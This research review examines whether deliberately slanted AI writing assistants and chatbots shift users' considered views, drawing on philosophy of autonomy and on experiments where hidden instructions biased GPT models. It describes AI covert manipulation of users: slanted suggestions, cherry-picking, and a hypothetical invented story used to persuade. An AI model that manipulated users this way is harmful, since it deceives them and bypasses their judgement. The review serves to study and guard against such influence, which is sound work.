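# Do AI Writing Assistants and Chatbots Change People's Considered Views?

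## What a considered view is, and how a study could detect a change in one

Language models are AI systems that learn to predict and produce text. They are used in chatbots, which answer people in conversation, and in writing assistants, which suggest words or sentences that a writer can accept, edit or ignore. Developers can slant either one towards one side of a question. In studies of how this affects users, participants write a short text with a slanted assistant, or argue with a chatbot about a policy or a conspiracy theory, and then report what they think. On average, their answers move towards the side the AI favoured. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest public study of this kind, in which more than 42,000 people in the UK argued about political topics with 19 language models. Afterwards, their attitudes differed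 from a control group's by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

A rating on such a scale is a stated view, meaning the answer a person gives when asked. A considered view is one the person still holds after having time to think, relevant information, the opposing case and knowledge of what influenced them. Experiments mostly measure stated views, but much of the worry and hope about AI influence concerns considered ones. The difference matters because some proposals would have AI systems aim for what people would want after reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, would judge a system partly by whether people later endorse where their interactions with it have led them. AI may also take part in that reflection, as in the studies *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) and *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), where AI agents guided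 people's thinking about policies and about their own plans.

### Beliefs, opinions and values

When a person "changes their mind", they can change a factual belief, a policy opinion or a value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, uses the example of someone deciding whether to support a local project that would clear a forest. The person may hold a factual belief about whether the land is degraded scrubland or a forest with endangered species. Their view on whether the project should go ahead is a policy opinion. The weight they give to protecting nature over meeting people's economic needs reflects their values. Sharma and colleagues follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining values as guiding principles that shape a person's judgments across many situations.

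A single survey question about the project cannot show whether a resident's factual beliefs or values have changed. A chatbot might convince a resident that the land is scrubland, which changes their opinion of the project but not their values. If the land really is scrubland, this is not a problem, because the resident has applied the same values to a new fact. A different conversation might lead the same resident to care less about forests. They would give the same survey answer, but the change would be more fundamental and would probably affect other decisions too.

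Factual beliefs also differ from values in that people can check them against the world. On Sharma and colleagues' account, each person has to discover their values for themselves, so only that person's judgement can show whether a new value is really their own. Philosophers have worked for decades on what such a judgement requires.

### Rawls, Frankfurt and Christman

The political philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of considered judgement. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) treats some of a person's moral judgements as better evidence of their moral sense than others. He sets aside judgements that people make with hesitation or little confidence, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the judgement. The rest are considered judgements, made by someone with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. Rawls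 was writing about justice, but he adds that similar criteria apply to considered judgements of any kind, so it seems fair to use them for opinions on policy. A study participant who rates a topic in a few seconds for a small payment may have the ability and the desire to judge correctly, but it is less clear that they have the opportunity.

Some philosophers object to excluding judgements that a person holds with low confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a person with far-right commitments who feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. If they discard every weakly held judgement, they lose the ones that reflection might have strengthened. Low confidence in a view is therefore a reason to examine it more closely, and perhaps a poor reason to ignore it.

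In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, a person starts with considered judgements and looks for general principles that would account for them. The principles and judgements will rarely fit at first, so the person goes back and forth, amending a principle or giving up a judgement, until the two agree. Rawls calls this state reflective equilibrium. A few judgements, such as that religious intolerance is unjust, serve as "provisional fixed points" that any principle has to fit. People are much less sure how wealth should be distributed, and they may look to the principles for guidance on that question.

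Suppose the resident in the forest example believes that towns should never clear woodland, but remembers approving when the town cleared a wood for a hospital. They can narrow the principle to allow for urgent needs, or conclude that the hospital was a mistake. Either way, they learn what their opinion rests on. The equilibrium may not last, because a new case or argument can upset it.

Rawls distinguishes a modest version of this process, which only tidies up the views a person already has, from a demanding one, which requires weighing every plausible alternative and all the relevant philosophical arguments for it. Later writers call these narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. Rawls prefers the wide version but doubts that anyone can reach it. Views are therefore considered to different degrees, and no experiment will find a participant whose view is fully considered. Wide reflection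 can also end in what Rawls calls a "radical shift", so a large change of mind after talking to a chatbot is not by itself a sign of bad influence.

Harry Frankfurt addressed a related problem about desires in a 1971 paper, which a Pomona College philosophy course explains step by step. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. In a second-order volition, which is stronger, the person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wishes the craving did not drive him, while a willing addict is delighted with the same craving. Frankfurt meant this as an account of free will, and later writers adopted it as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Reflective endorsement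 is a wider application of the same idea, in which a person examines a view or value, and how they came to hold it, and approves.

But approval can itself be a product of the influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), critics have argued that a manipulated person's reflective judgements may be just as tainted as the desires they assess. Adding a third level of approval doesn't solve the problem, because that approval could be tainted too. The willing addict shows a further weakness. He would have the craving whatever he thought of it, so his approval does nothing to sustain it.

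John Christman responded by bringing in the person's history. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he grants that no person is self-made and that outside influences explain everyone's values, and he asks which histories leave a value the person's own. Mele (1993) quotes Christman's conditions in full in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Their lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and their reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

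*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes a later version, from 2009, that concerns a person's basic values and commitments. The person reflects at length, in fact or in imagination, on a value and how they came to hold it, under a variety of conditions. If they would feel alienated from the value, judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of their life, it is not their own. Otherwise it is. Quante finds this test too weak, because if only deep alienation disqualifies a value, many values that people half disown will pass. There is also a gap between the theory and the experiments, since Christman's 1991 paper leaves open whether the model applies to beliefs at all, and a rating of a tax proposal is hardly a basic commitment. Researchers can use the conditions as a guide to what to look for, but not as a ready-made measure.

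People can form considered views with help from others. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) gives a classroom example. A student believes that knowledge is justified true belief, and that looking at a watch is a good way to learn the time. A teacher then describes a watch that has stopped but happens to show the right time. Most people conclude that someone who reads this watch does not *know* the time, and they revise their definition of knowledge. If the student does the same, the change is their own, even though the teacher supplied the example, because they judged it for themselves.

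### Persuasion and manipulation

The watch example works because the student can inspect the reason and reject it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) similarly define "persuasion" as any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Simon uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for influence through reasons people can inspect, and contrasts it with manipulation.

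El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always harms the process, because it bypasses or counters the person's judgement. Whether it also harms the outcome depends on what the person comes to believe or do. Rational persuasion doesn't harm the process but can still harm the outcome, as when good advice leads someone to cook a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

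El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. With slanted assistants, the case that is hard to classify is cherry-picking, which El-Sayed and colleagues list as a way of steering a choice. Every sentence may be true, and the reader can check each reason given, but has no way to check the reasons the assistant left out.

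The size of a shift also doesn't show which kind of influence produced it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They counted manipulative cues in the model's messages and separately measured changes in belief and behaviour. How often the model used these cues did not consistently predict how successful it was. They call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change.

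### Six tests for a shift

The conditions that Rawls, Frankfurt and Christman set out suggest six separate things that researchers could do once they have measured a shift in views.

The simplest test is to wait and ask again. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium* lists judgements that are unstable over time among those a person should drop before reflecting. Persistence is the share of an initial shift that remains at a later follow-up. If a group moved by 10 points and is 4 points from the control group a month later, persistence is 40%. A shift that fades within days was probably not a change in a considered view, although people do forget good arguments. A shift that lasts is only weak evidence of such a change, because prejudices and misremembered facts last too.

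One test, drawn from Christman, is to disclose what caused the shift. After the task, researchers tell participants that the AI was slanted and in which direction, then ask for their view again. If the shift disappears, it depended on participants not knowing its source. If it persists, they may have found the reasons good, or the influence may have been too strong for disclosure to undo. Christman raises the second possibility against a similar proposal by Robert Young, arguing that strong enough conditioning could make people identify with a desire even after they learn its source. Akbulut and colleagues' design debriefs participants only after they have given their final stance, so the debriefing protects them but doesn't test whether the shift would survive disclosure.

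Wide reflective equilibrium requires people to consider opposing arguments, so researchers can show participants the best arguments on the other side and measure their views again. Good counterarguments would move almost anyone back a little, so the useful comparison is with a control group that reads the same counterarguments but has not used the AI. If the two groups now agree, the original shift came from hearing only one side, while a remaining gap means the new view has held up against at least those counterarguments. This test is the most likely to detect an assistant that persuades by cherry-picking.

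When a view rests on reasons, a change in it should also spread to connected views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes wide equilibrium as coherence across everything in a person's thought that bears on the issue. A resident who comes to believe that rare birds nest in the forest should also worry about the planned road beside it. If a participant's view changes only on the exact item the AI discussed, they may have picked up an answer without the reason behind it, though some facts bear on only one question. A change that spreads doesn't prove that the person reached it independently, either. Christman notes that someone else could condition a person to have a whole set of desires that fit together perfectly.

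Researchers can look at participants' behaviour to check whether they meant the answers they marked on a scale. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, asked participants to make a commitment in principle and then one involving money. If people give something up to act on a new view, that view has become at least one of their motives. This doesn't show that they endorse it, because people can act on desires they reject, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does. Failure to act is also weak evidence that someone lacks a considered view, since plenty of people hold one on climate policy and never write to their representative about it.

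Endorsement comes closest to the definition of a considered view, but it is the hardest to test well. Researchers would ask participants to examine the new view and how they came to hold it, then say whether they stand by it. If they reject it, the result is fairly easy to interpret. Sharma and colleagues, for example, found users who had sent messages the AI drafted for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". It is harder to interpret the result when participants endorse the view. *Constructive Alignment* quantifies reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, judging by the preferences they have at the end of a process, supports the path that brought them there. But a process that changes someone's preferences also changes how they judge that process, so a thorough enough influence would score well. Endorsement is stronger evidence when the person has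 also heard the other side and the AI being studied did not guide the reflection.

The tests can disagree when someone acquires a true belief through a trick. Suppose a chatbot tells a hesitant parent an invented story about a child in the next street who died of measles. The parent comes to believe, correctly, that the vaccine is much safer than the disease, keeps believing it for years, views other vaccines more favourably and makes the vaccination appointment. The change passes the tests of persistence, spread and behaviour, but in El-Sayed and colleagues' terms it involves a harmful process, with no apparent harm in the outcome.

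Then the parent finds out about the story. If the parent then gives up the belief, it was never a considered one, even though losing it takes the parent further from the truth. If the parent has read the safety data in the meantime and keeps the belief, it has become considered despite its origin. The reader of the stopped watch similarly had the right time but the wrong grounds for believing it. The six tests measure how a person holds a view, not whether the view is correct. When a factual belief shifts, a study should report accuracy separately.

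### Reading the numbers

All six tests presuppose that the AI caused the shift, which researchers establish by random assignment. They randomly assign people to talk to the AI or join a control group, so that the groups differ on average only in that respect and researchers can attribute any later gap beyond chance to the AI. The meaning of that gap depends on what the control group did. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, everyone rated a belief from 0 to 100 and then either chatted with a model for at least five exchanges or turned over information cards. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the full effect of one-sided material.

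Preregistration guards against selective reporting. Before collecting data, researchers file a public record of their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis. Without that record, a team could measure twenty outcomes and report only those that changed. Even if there were no real effect on any of them, on average one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert shifts into standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the answers in a sample spread around their average. If a treatment moves the average answer by 5 points on a 100-point scale and the SD is 25, the effect is 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2 SD. A shift of 0.3 points on a 7-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.2 SD, so the two effects count as equally large. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average treated person at about the 58th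 percentile of the control group. However, the converted effect depends on how much the sample's answers vary. Among people who already largely agree with each other, the SD might be only 10, and the same 5-point shift would be 0.5 SD.

Outside the laboratory, many people never use the tool researchers offer them. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not they used it. If 1,000 people receive access to a chatbot, 600 use it and shift their views by 5 points on average, and the other 400 do not shift, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. This is smaller than the effect on users, but it keeps the benefit of random assignment. People who choose to open a chatbot may differ from those who don't, and comparing only the users with the control group would mix that difference into the result.

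All of these figures are averages, so they don't show how the change was spread across people, which matters a good deal for considered views. A mean shift of 5 points could come from everybody moving by 5, or from one person in ten moving by 50 while the rest stayed put. Some people switched sides on the question in the second case, but it's possible that hardly anyone did in the first.

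## Experiments in which people wrote with a slanted assistant

Earlier studies had suggested that biased text suggestions could influence people's film and restaurant reviews. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first experiment on whether such suggestions also change opinions on a public issue. The researchers had 1,506 people in the US write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on a mock-up of Reddit. A randomly chosen third, the control group, wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant running on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which the researchers slanted in favour of social media for about half of these people and against it for the rest.

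About 1.5 seconds after a writer paused, grey text appeared that continued their sentence. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, request another suggestion or keep typing. To create the slant, Jakesch and colleagues attached a hidden instruction to the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early trials the model tended to produce text that agreed with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. This mostly worked, and judges rated 86% of the model's complete-sentence suggestions as supporting the intended side. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong to find out what such an assistant could do. They expect most assistants in everyday use to be less one-sided.

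### Effects on the text and on the writer

A separate group of 500 people judged whether each sentence in the finished posts argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). Participants with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

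Jakesch and colleagues also scored each sentence 1 for good, −1 for bad and 0 for anything else. On this scale, the average post moved 0.29 towards the assistant's side (0.25 to 0.33), or about 0.5 SD. In a five-sentence post, that is like one or two sentences changing from neutral to favourable.

Some participants may have accepted text they didn't believe because they were working for a fixed payment and wanted to finish. Judging by the logs, this seems to explain part of the effect. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted 11.5% whole, but about one in ten let the assistant write more than three-quarters of the post. People who finished in under 160 seconds wrote posts that differed from the control group's by 0.38 (0.31 to 0.45). Among those who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time for five sentences, the difference was 0.20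 (0.13 to 0.27).

The researchers didn't assign the writing times, and slow writers may have had firmer opinions or more to say from the start, so the difference doesn't show that slowing down protects people. The breakdown by time also covers only the posts, so it leaves open whether the quick writers' own opinions moved more.

The researchers later asked everyone whether, overall, social media is good for society. In the control group, 35% said yes and 33% said no. With the favourable assistant, 45% said yes. If the answers are treated as points on a scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 SD in the other direction. These shifts were less than half the size of the effect on the posts, although the two measures are too different for an exact comparison. Anyone who judged these people's opinions from their posts would have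 overestimated how far those opinions had moved.

If the rise from 35% to 45% was not due to chance, at least one person in ten answered yes who would otherwise have answered something else. The question allowed only three answers, so nobody can tell how far those people moved. Someone already close to yes might have moved only slightly.

The two groups used assistants with opposite slants, and their answers moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, so the slant is the likely explanation. Having any assistant might affect people's answers, perhaps because it makes the task easier and leaves them feeling better about technology, but that would push both groups the same way.

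One weakness of the experiment is that Jakesch and colleagues did not record participants' opinions beforehand, because they feared that people would stick to an answer they had already given. Instead, they asked at the end what participants had thought before joining the discussion. Random assignment should have made the average earlier opinion roughly equal in every group, yet the treatment shifted these recollections too, by 0.14 SD. Some participants may have misremembered their old view as closer to their new one, or adjusted their account of it to sound consistent.

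Most participants also failed to notice the slant. When the assistant supported a participant's likely view, only 10% said that its suggestions were unbalanced. When it contradicted their view, 30% did, but more than half agreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Only 34% of participants whose view the assistant supported, and about 20% of the others, thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

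### Suggestions compared with a list of arguments

The social media experiment couldn't show whether the suggestions had any effect beyond that of an ordinary list of arguments. Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, Jakesch and four colleagues investigated this in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in all, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments in detail.

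In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others received suggestions of about 24 words each from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had slanted in favour of testing. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics, to make the purpose of the study harder to guess.

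People who had written with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than people who had written without help. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives a similar figure, on a scale from 1 for no to 5 for yes, with 3 for "not sure". Neither account gives a confidence interval or the spread of the answers, so readers cannot convert the shift to standard deviations (SD) and compare it with the 0.2 SD in the social media experiment.

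The arguments themselves, the experience of having an assistant, and the repeated interruptions all contribute to the gap between people who had suggestions and people who had no help. Comparing the list of arguments with no help isolates the effect of the arguments. The most informative comparison is between the suggestions and the list, because both groups saw arguments from the same side, but only the suggestions group saw them while writing. The suggestions had the stronger effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude in their abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, that the influence does not come only from making one side's information easier to bring to mind.

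This seems right, but the list differed from the suggestions in more than one way. People read the list once, before they started writing. The suggestions came back whenever they paused, and each one continued what they had just typed. Participants with suggestions may have paid more attention to the arguments, or seen arguments that fitted their own essay better. So the way an assistant delivers arguments matters, but we can't tell from this experiment which feature of the delivery is responsible.

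It also lacked a neutral assistant, and every suggestion favoured testing, so it could not compare opposite slants as the social media experiment did. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), an experiment on gender bias in career-plan essays, people write with no AI, with a neutral assistant or with a biased one. Comparing the neutral assistant with no AI shows the effect of having help, and comparing the biased assistant with the neutral one shows the added effect of the slant.

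### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions about standardized testing accepted none of them, but Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also reports this result. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that "mere exposure to the suggestions may be enough". If so, people could not protect themselves just by declining the suggestions.

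This evidence is weaker than the comparisons between whole groups, because participants chose whether to accept any suggestions. Nobody knows which members of the control group would also have refused every suggestion.

Suppose the control group's average answer on testing is 3.0, and every group includes some people who already favour testing, have their arguments ready and average 3.5. Those among them who are assigned an assistant rarely pause as they type and accept none of its suggestions. Comparing them with the whole control group would show an apparent shift of half a point, even if the suggestions had no effect on them.

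The bias could also be in the opposite direction. In the social media experiment, people whose views probably conflicted with the assistant's accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened with testing, those who accepted no suggestions would have started further from the AI's side, and a comparison with the control group would understate how far they had moved. Both kinds of people could have taken part, and a survey taken only after the writing can't separate them.

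Writers who accept none of the suggestions can still take ideas from them. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found that writers often developed ideas the AI had suggested while feeling in full control of their text. Researchers could test mere exposure more directly by showing suggestions to a random group of participants and disabling the key that accepts them. Because no one in that group could accept a suggestion, whatever their opinions, the comparison with the control group would be fair.

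### Views measured weeks beforehand

In their other experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues filled the main gap in the social media study by recording participants' opinions weeks before they wrote anything. The 1,097 participants each wrote about one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant ran on the more advanced GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant completed the sentence by saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

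Participants who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group, which wrote an essay on the same topics, did not shift. Because the researchers measured opinions at the start, they could follow each person's change instead of only comparing group averages at the end. The weeks between the two measurements also made people less likely to remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency, the problem Jakesch and colleagues had wanted to avoid. If writing about an issue were enough to change people's minds in a particular direction, or if the news had moved opinion in the meantime, the control group should have moved too.

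The result also extends the finding beyond social media to subjects on which people have stronger commitments. Jakesch and colleagues had chosen their topic partly because they did not expect people to have entrenched views on it. Opinions on the death penalty are often entrenched, and many people connect them with values such as mercy or just punishment. Still, a shift in someone's answer does not show that those values changed. In the example from Science News, the suggestion is a claim about constitutional law, which a participant could accept without caring any more or less about the people on death row.

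As in the social media study, few people noticed the assistant's slant or its influence on them. About three-quarters of the participants who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

### Warnings and debriefing

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that people would resist the assistant if they knew about its bias. In the experiment with four topics, the researchers therefore warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and debriefed others right after they finished. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift.

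A warning tests whether people can guard against a slant when they know to expect one. Only the debriefing, which comes after the influence, serves as the disclosure test. The new opinions appear to have passed it, which is some reason to treat these shifts as more than slips of attention.

There are reasons to be cautious about that reading. Christman argues that a strong enough influence can outlast its disclosure. Participants also mostly didn't believe the assistant had affected them, and someone who learns that the suggestions were biased but is sure they ignored the bias has no reason to revise their opinion. The researchers had each participant's answer from weeks before, so they could have addressed this by showing people both answers and asking which one they stood by.

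It also matters what participants were told about the assistant. Dolan writes that the researchers explicitly warned people about the tool's bias. Science News compares the warning to the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. None of the three mentions that participants were told which side the assistant favoured. Someone who hears only that an AI may be unreliable can't know which way to correct their opinion.

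Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue with people openly. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a language model instructed to change their minds about a political topic. Some first read a short notice explaining that developers and others can prompt such models to persuade, and that a model may present information selectively. Across both experiments, the notice cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In one experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take, and this worked about as well as the general notice. So the warnings in the writing experiment may not have failed because they didn't say which side the assistant favored, at least when people read them beforehand.

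The two results may conflict less than they seem to. In the smaller of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, with 1,216 participants, the estimated reduction from the general notice was 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. This was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), with a confidence interval from a reduction of 6.5 points to almost exactly zero. Only their larger experiment, with 1,992 people, established the effect clearly. In the writing experiment with four topics, Williams-Ceci and colleagues divided 1,097 people among a control group, an assistant without any notice, a warning and a debriefing, so they could easily have missed a modest reduction. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci as saying that telling people about the bias "didn't reliably reduce" the influence, which is a weaker claim than that warnings have no effect.

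The two situations may still differ. Someone arguing with a chatbot can recognise each message as an attempt to persuade them, and if they have been warned, they know how to treat it. A writing assistant suggests the second half of the writer's own sentence. People may find it harder to view that suggestion critically, but no single experiment has yet given both groups the same warning.

### Gendered suggestions in job evaluations

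A slanted assistant might affect how people see each other, as well as their opinions on policies such as fracking or testing. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) tested whether suggestions could be used for a helpful purpose, to weaken the stereotype that women are warm and men are competent. The wording of people's evaluations changed a good deal and their impressions of the candidate's warmth changed somewhat, but their views of her competence and their decision about whom to hire hardly changed.

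The 672 participants read the résumés of two equally qualified candidates for a job as a financial analyst, Jennifer and John. They then wrote about 150 words on each candidate, without the résumés in view, using an assistant running on GPT-4o. The suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive neutral suggestions, stereotypical ones such as "friendly and approachable", or counter-stereotypical ones such as "confident in financial analysis". Participants had to look at suggestions at least eight times but did not have to accept any. Because the control group, which received neutral suggestions for Jennifer, also had an assistant, differences between the groups reflect the slant of the suggestions and not the effect of having help. No group wrote unaided, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have written without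 an assistant.

People accepted 73% of the suggestions they saw for Jennifer, and 39% of the words in their evaluations of her came from the assistant. Counter-stereotypical suggestions raised the share of competence-related words by 3 percentage points compared with neutral ones, and stereotypical suggestions raised the share of warmth-related words by the same amount.

Participants then compared the candidates on seven-point scales. Those who had received counter-stereotypical suggestions rated Jennifer 0.39 points lower on warmth and 0.30 points lower on friendliness than the control group did. Stereotypical suggestions raised the same ratings by 0.35 and 0.42 points. The effects on competence were much weaker. Stereotypical suggestions lowered her rating for technical skill by 0.28 points, but counter-stereotypical suggestions did not raise any of the competence ratings, including leadership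 and confidence, by a statistically significant amount.

When Liu and colleagues asked whom participants would trust to lead a difficult project, 98 people chose Jennifer after counter-stereotypical suggestions and 75 after stereotypical ones, out of about 223 in each group. The difference cannot be attributed entirely to either type of suggestion, because the counter-stereotypical group did not differ reliably from the control group. Participants who had written about a more assertive Jennifer were also less likely to choose her over John as someone they would enjoy working with (126, compared with 149 in the control group).

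The decisions changed least. Participants chose Jennifer for the job 44% of the time after counter-stereotypical suggestions, 41% after neutral ones and 39% after stereotypical ones, differences that could easily be due to chance. On pay, the control group offered her $984 less than John on average. After counter-stereotypical suggestions the gap was $356, which was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues describe the gap as eliminated, but their tests can't show this because they compared Jennifer's pay with John's separately within each group. To show that the suggestions narrowed the gap, they would need to compare the gaps between groups, since one gap can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them is small.

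At least some of the changed ratings have a simpler explanation than a change in attitude. Participants could see their own evaluations while they rated the candidates, but no longer the résumés. Someone who had just accepted the phrase "less approachable in group settings" could reread it and mark Jennifer down for warmth. The researchers had also slightly altered the résumé information on which the slanted suggestions were based, so that a letter from Jennifer's supervisor emphasised either her warmth or her competence. Participants may have taken the suggestions as facts about Jennifer that they had forgotten.

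In that case, participants changed a factual belief about one invented person but kept their general view of women. The experiment did not measure that view, so it can't show whether anyone's stereotype weakened. It still suggests a practical risk, because a manager who writes a reference with a slanted assistant and rereads it a year later when deciding on a promotion would be in much the same position as these participants.

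### Persistence and the remaining tests

All of these experiments measured opinions in the same sitting as the writing. Jakesch and colleagues called the shift "likely transient" when discussing whether the study had harmed anyone, but they had no later measurement to support this. Williams-Ceci and colleagues leave open whether the shifts they found would last for weeks, or grow with daily use of the same assistant. The closest evidence comes from a study of a chatbot rather than a writing assistant. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot slanted in favour of social media moved users' views by 0.168 SD at first and 0.101 SD three weeks later.

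None of the writing experiments tested whether a shift would last once people heard the opposing case, which is a serious gap when the assistant has argued mostly for one side. There is slightly more evidence on whether the shifts spread to related opinions. Besides their general question, Jakesch and colleagues asked about social media's effects on relationships and mental health, its role in spreading false information, and whether the government should regulate the companies. The shifts of about 0.2 SD are for the general question only, so the answers to the specific questions deserve as much attention as that result.

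There is even less evidence from behaviour, and no participant had to give anything up for a new opinion. Writing a post is a kind of behaviour, but participants wrote for a mock-up that no real community would read, and Liu and colleagues asked about imaginary jobs and salaries.

Jakesch and colleagues inadvertently came close to testing endorsement. Some time after the experiment, they wrote to participants, explained how the assistant had worked and what effect it had, and linked to a neutral overview of the arguments for and against social media. A total of 1,469 people from the main experiment and its pilot studies completed this follow-up, taking a median of 109 seconds. The researchers invited comments on the study, which were very positive, but did not report asking participants again whether social media is good for society.

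## How writing with suggestions changes what people think

Someone whose survey answer changes may have weighed a new argument and found it convincing, or may have stopped looking for arguments of their own. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. To study the process, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the US and the UK who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 of the 1,506 writing sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded for their experiment.

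In each interview, the researcher replayed the participant's session, including every suggestion as it had appeared, and paused to ask what they had been thinking. A replay helps people remember, but they can still invent a plausible account of what they were thinking. Questions such as "What did this suggestion make you think?" may also have made the suggestions seem more important than they were at the time.

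### From having ideas to judging them

Psychologists have usually described writing as starting from memory. A writer reads the question, recalls relevant experiences and facts, and then looks for words. Bhat and colleagues' participants began this way. One planned to write about how social media helps people with particular interests find each other. But when participants paused for a second or two, a suggested sentence appeared at the cursor, and they found it hard not to read it. One participant said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." That participant started typing fast enough to keep suggestions from appearing.

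When people read a suggestion, they asked themselves whether they agreed with it, and they often did. Some pointed out that this took less effort than working out what to say about social media. Some accepted sentences only because they didn't contradict anything they had planned to say. Others admired the prose, and one took the vocabulary as a sign that the author had researched the subject. This participant read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then began pressing the tab key to accept suggestions without reading to the end.

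After accepting a sentence, people adapted it and built on it. One participant accepted two general sentences about social media connecting people, felt they needed to explain why they had said so, and then wrote about their own experience. The same participant wasn't sure that the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" but kept the rest of the sentence.

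Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes took their topic from it. Two participants, for example, wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disagreed with. Bhat and colleagues call the overall pattern "reactive writing", in which people draw on their own experience more to respond to ideas than to come up with them.

Participants nevertheless felt in control, and they could reject, edit or delete anything. One said the assistant hadn't influenced them, because they had turned down some of its suggestions. But participants couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. Suppose a writer believes five good things and five bad things about social media, and the assistant mentions only the bad ones. The writer can honestly agree with each suggestion and still write a post that leaves out half of what they believe.

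Something like this happened to a participant who had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another participant, watching the replay, saw that they had moved away from their original neutral stance but was "fine with it". This is slight evidence that they endorsed the change. However, the researchers revealed the assistant's slant only after the interview, so this person approved of the change without knowing an important part of its cause.

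### What the session logs add

The logs support the claim that judging suggestions takes a good deal of a writer's attention. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on screen for 109 to 112 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the control group's pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds, so people apparently spent at least 37 to 42 seconds evaluating what the assistant offered.

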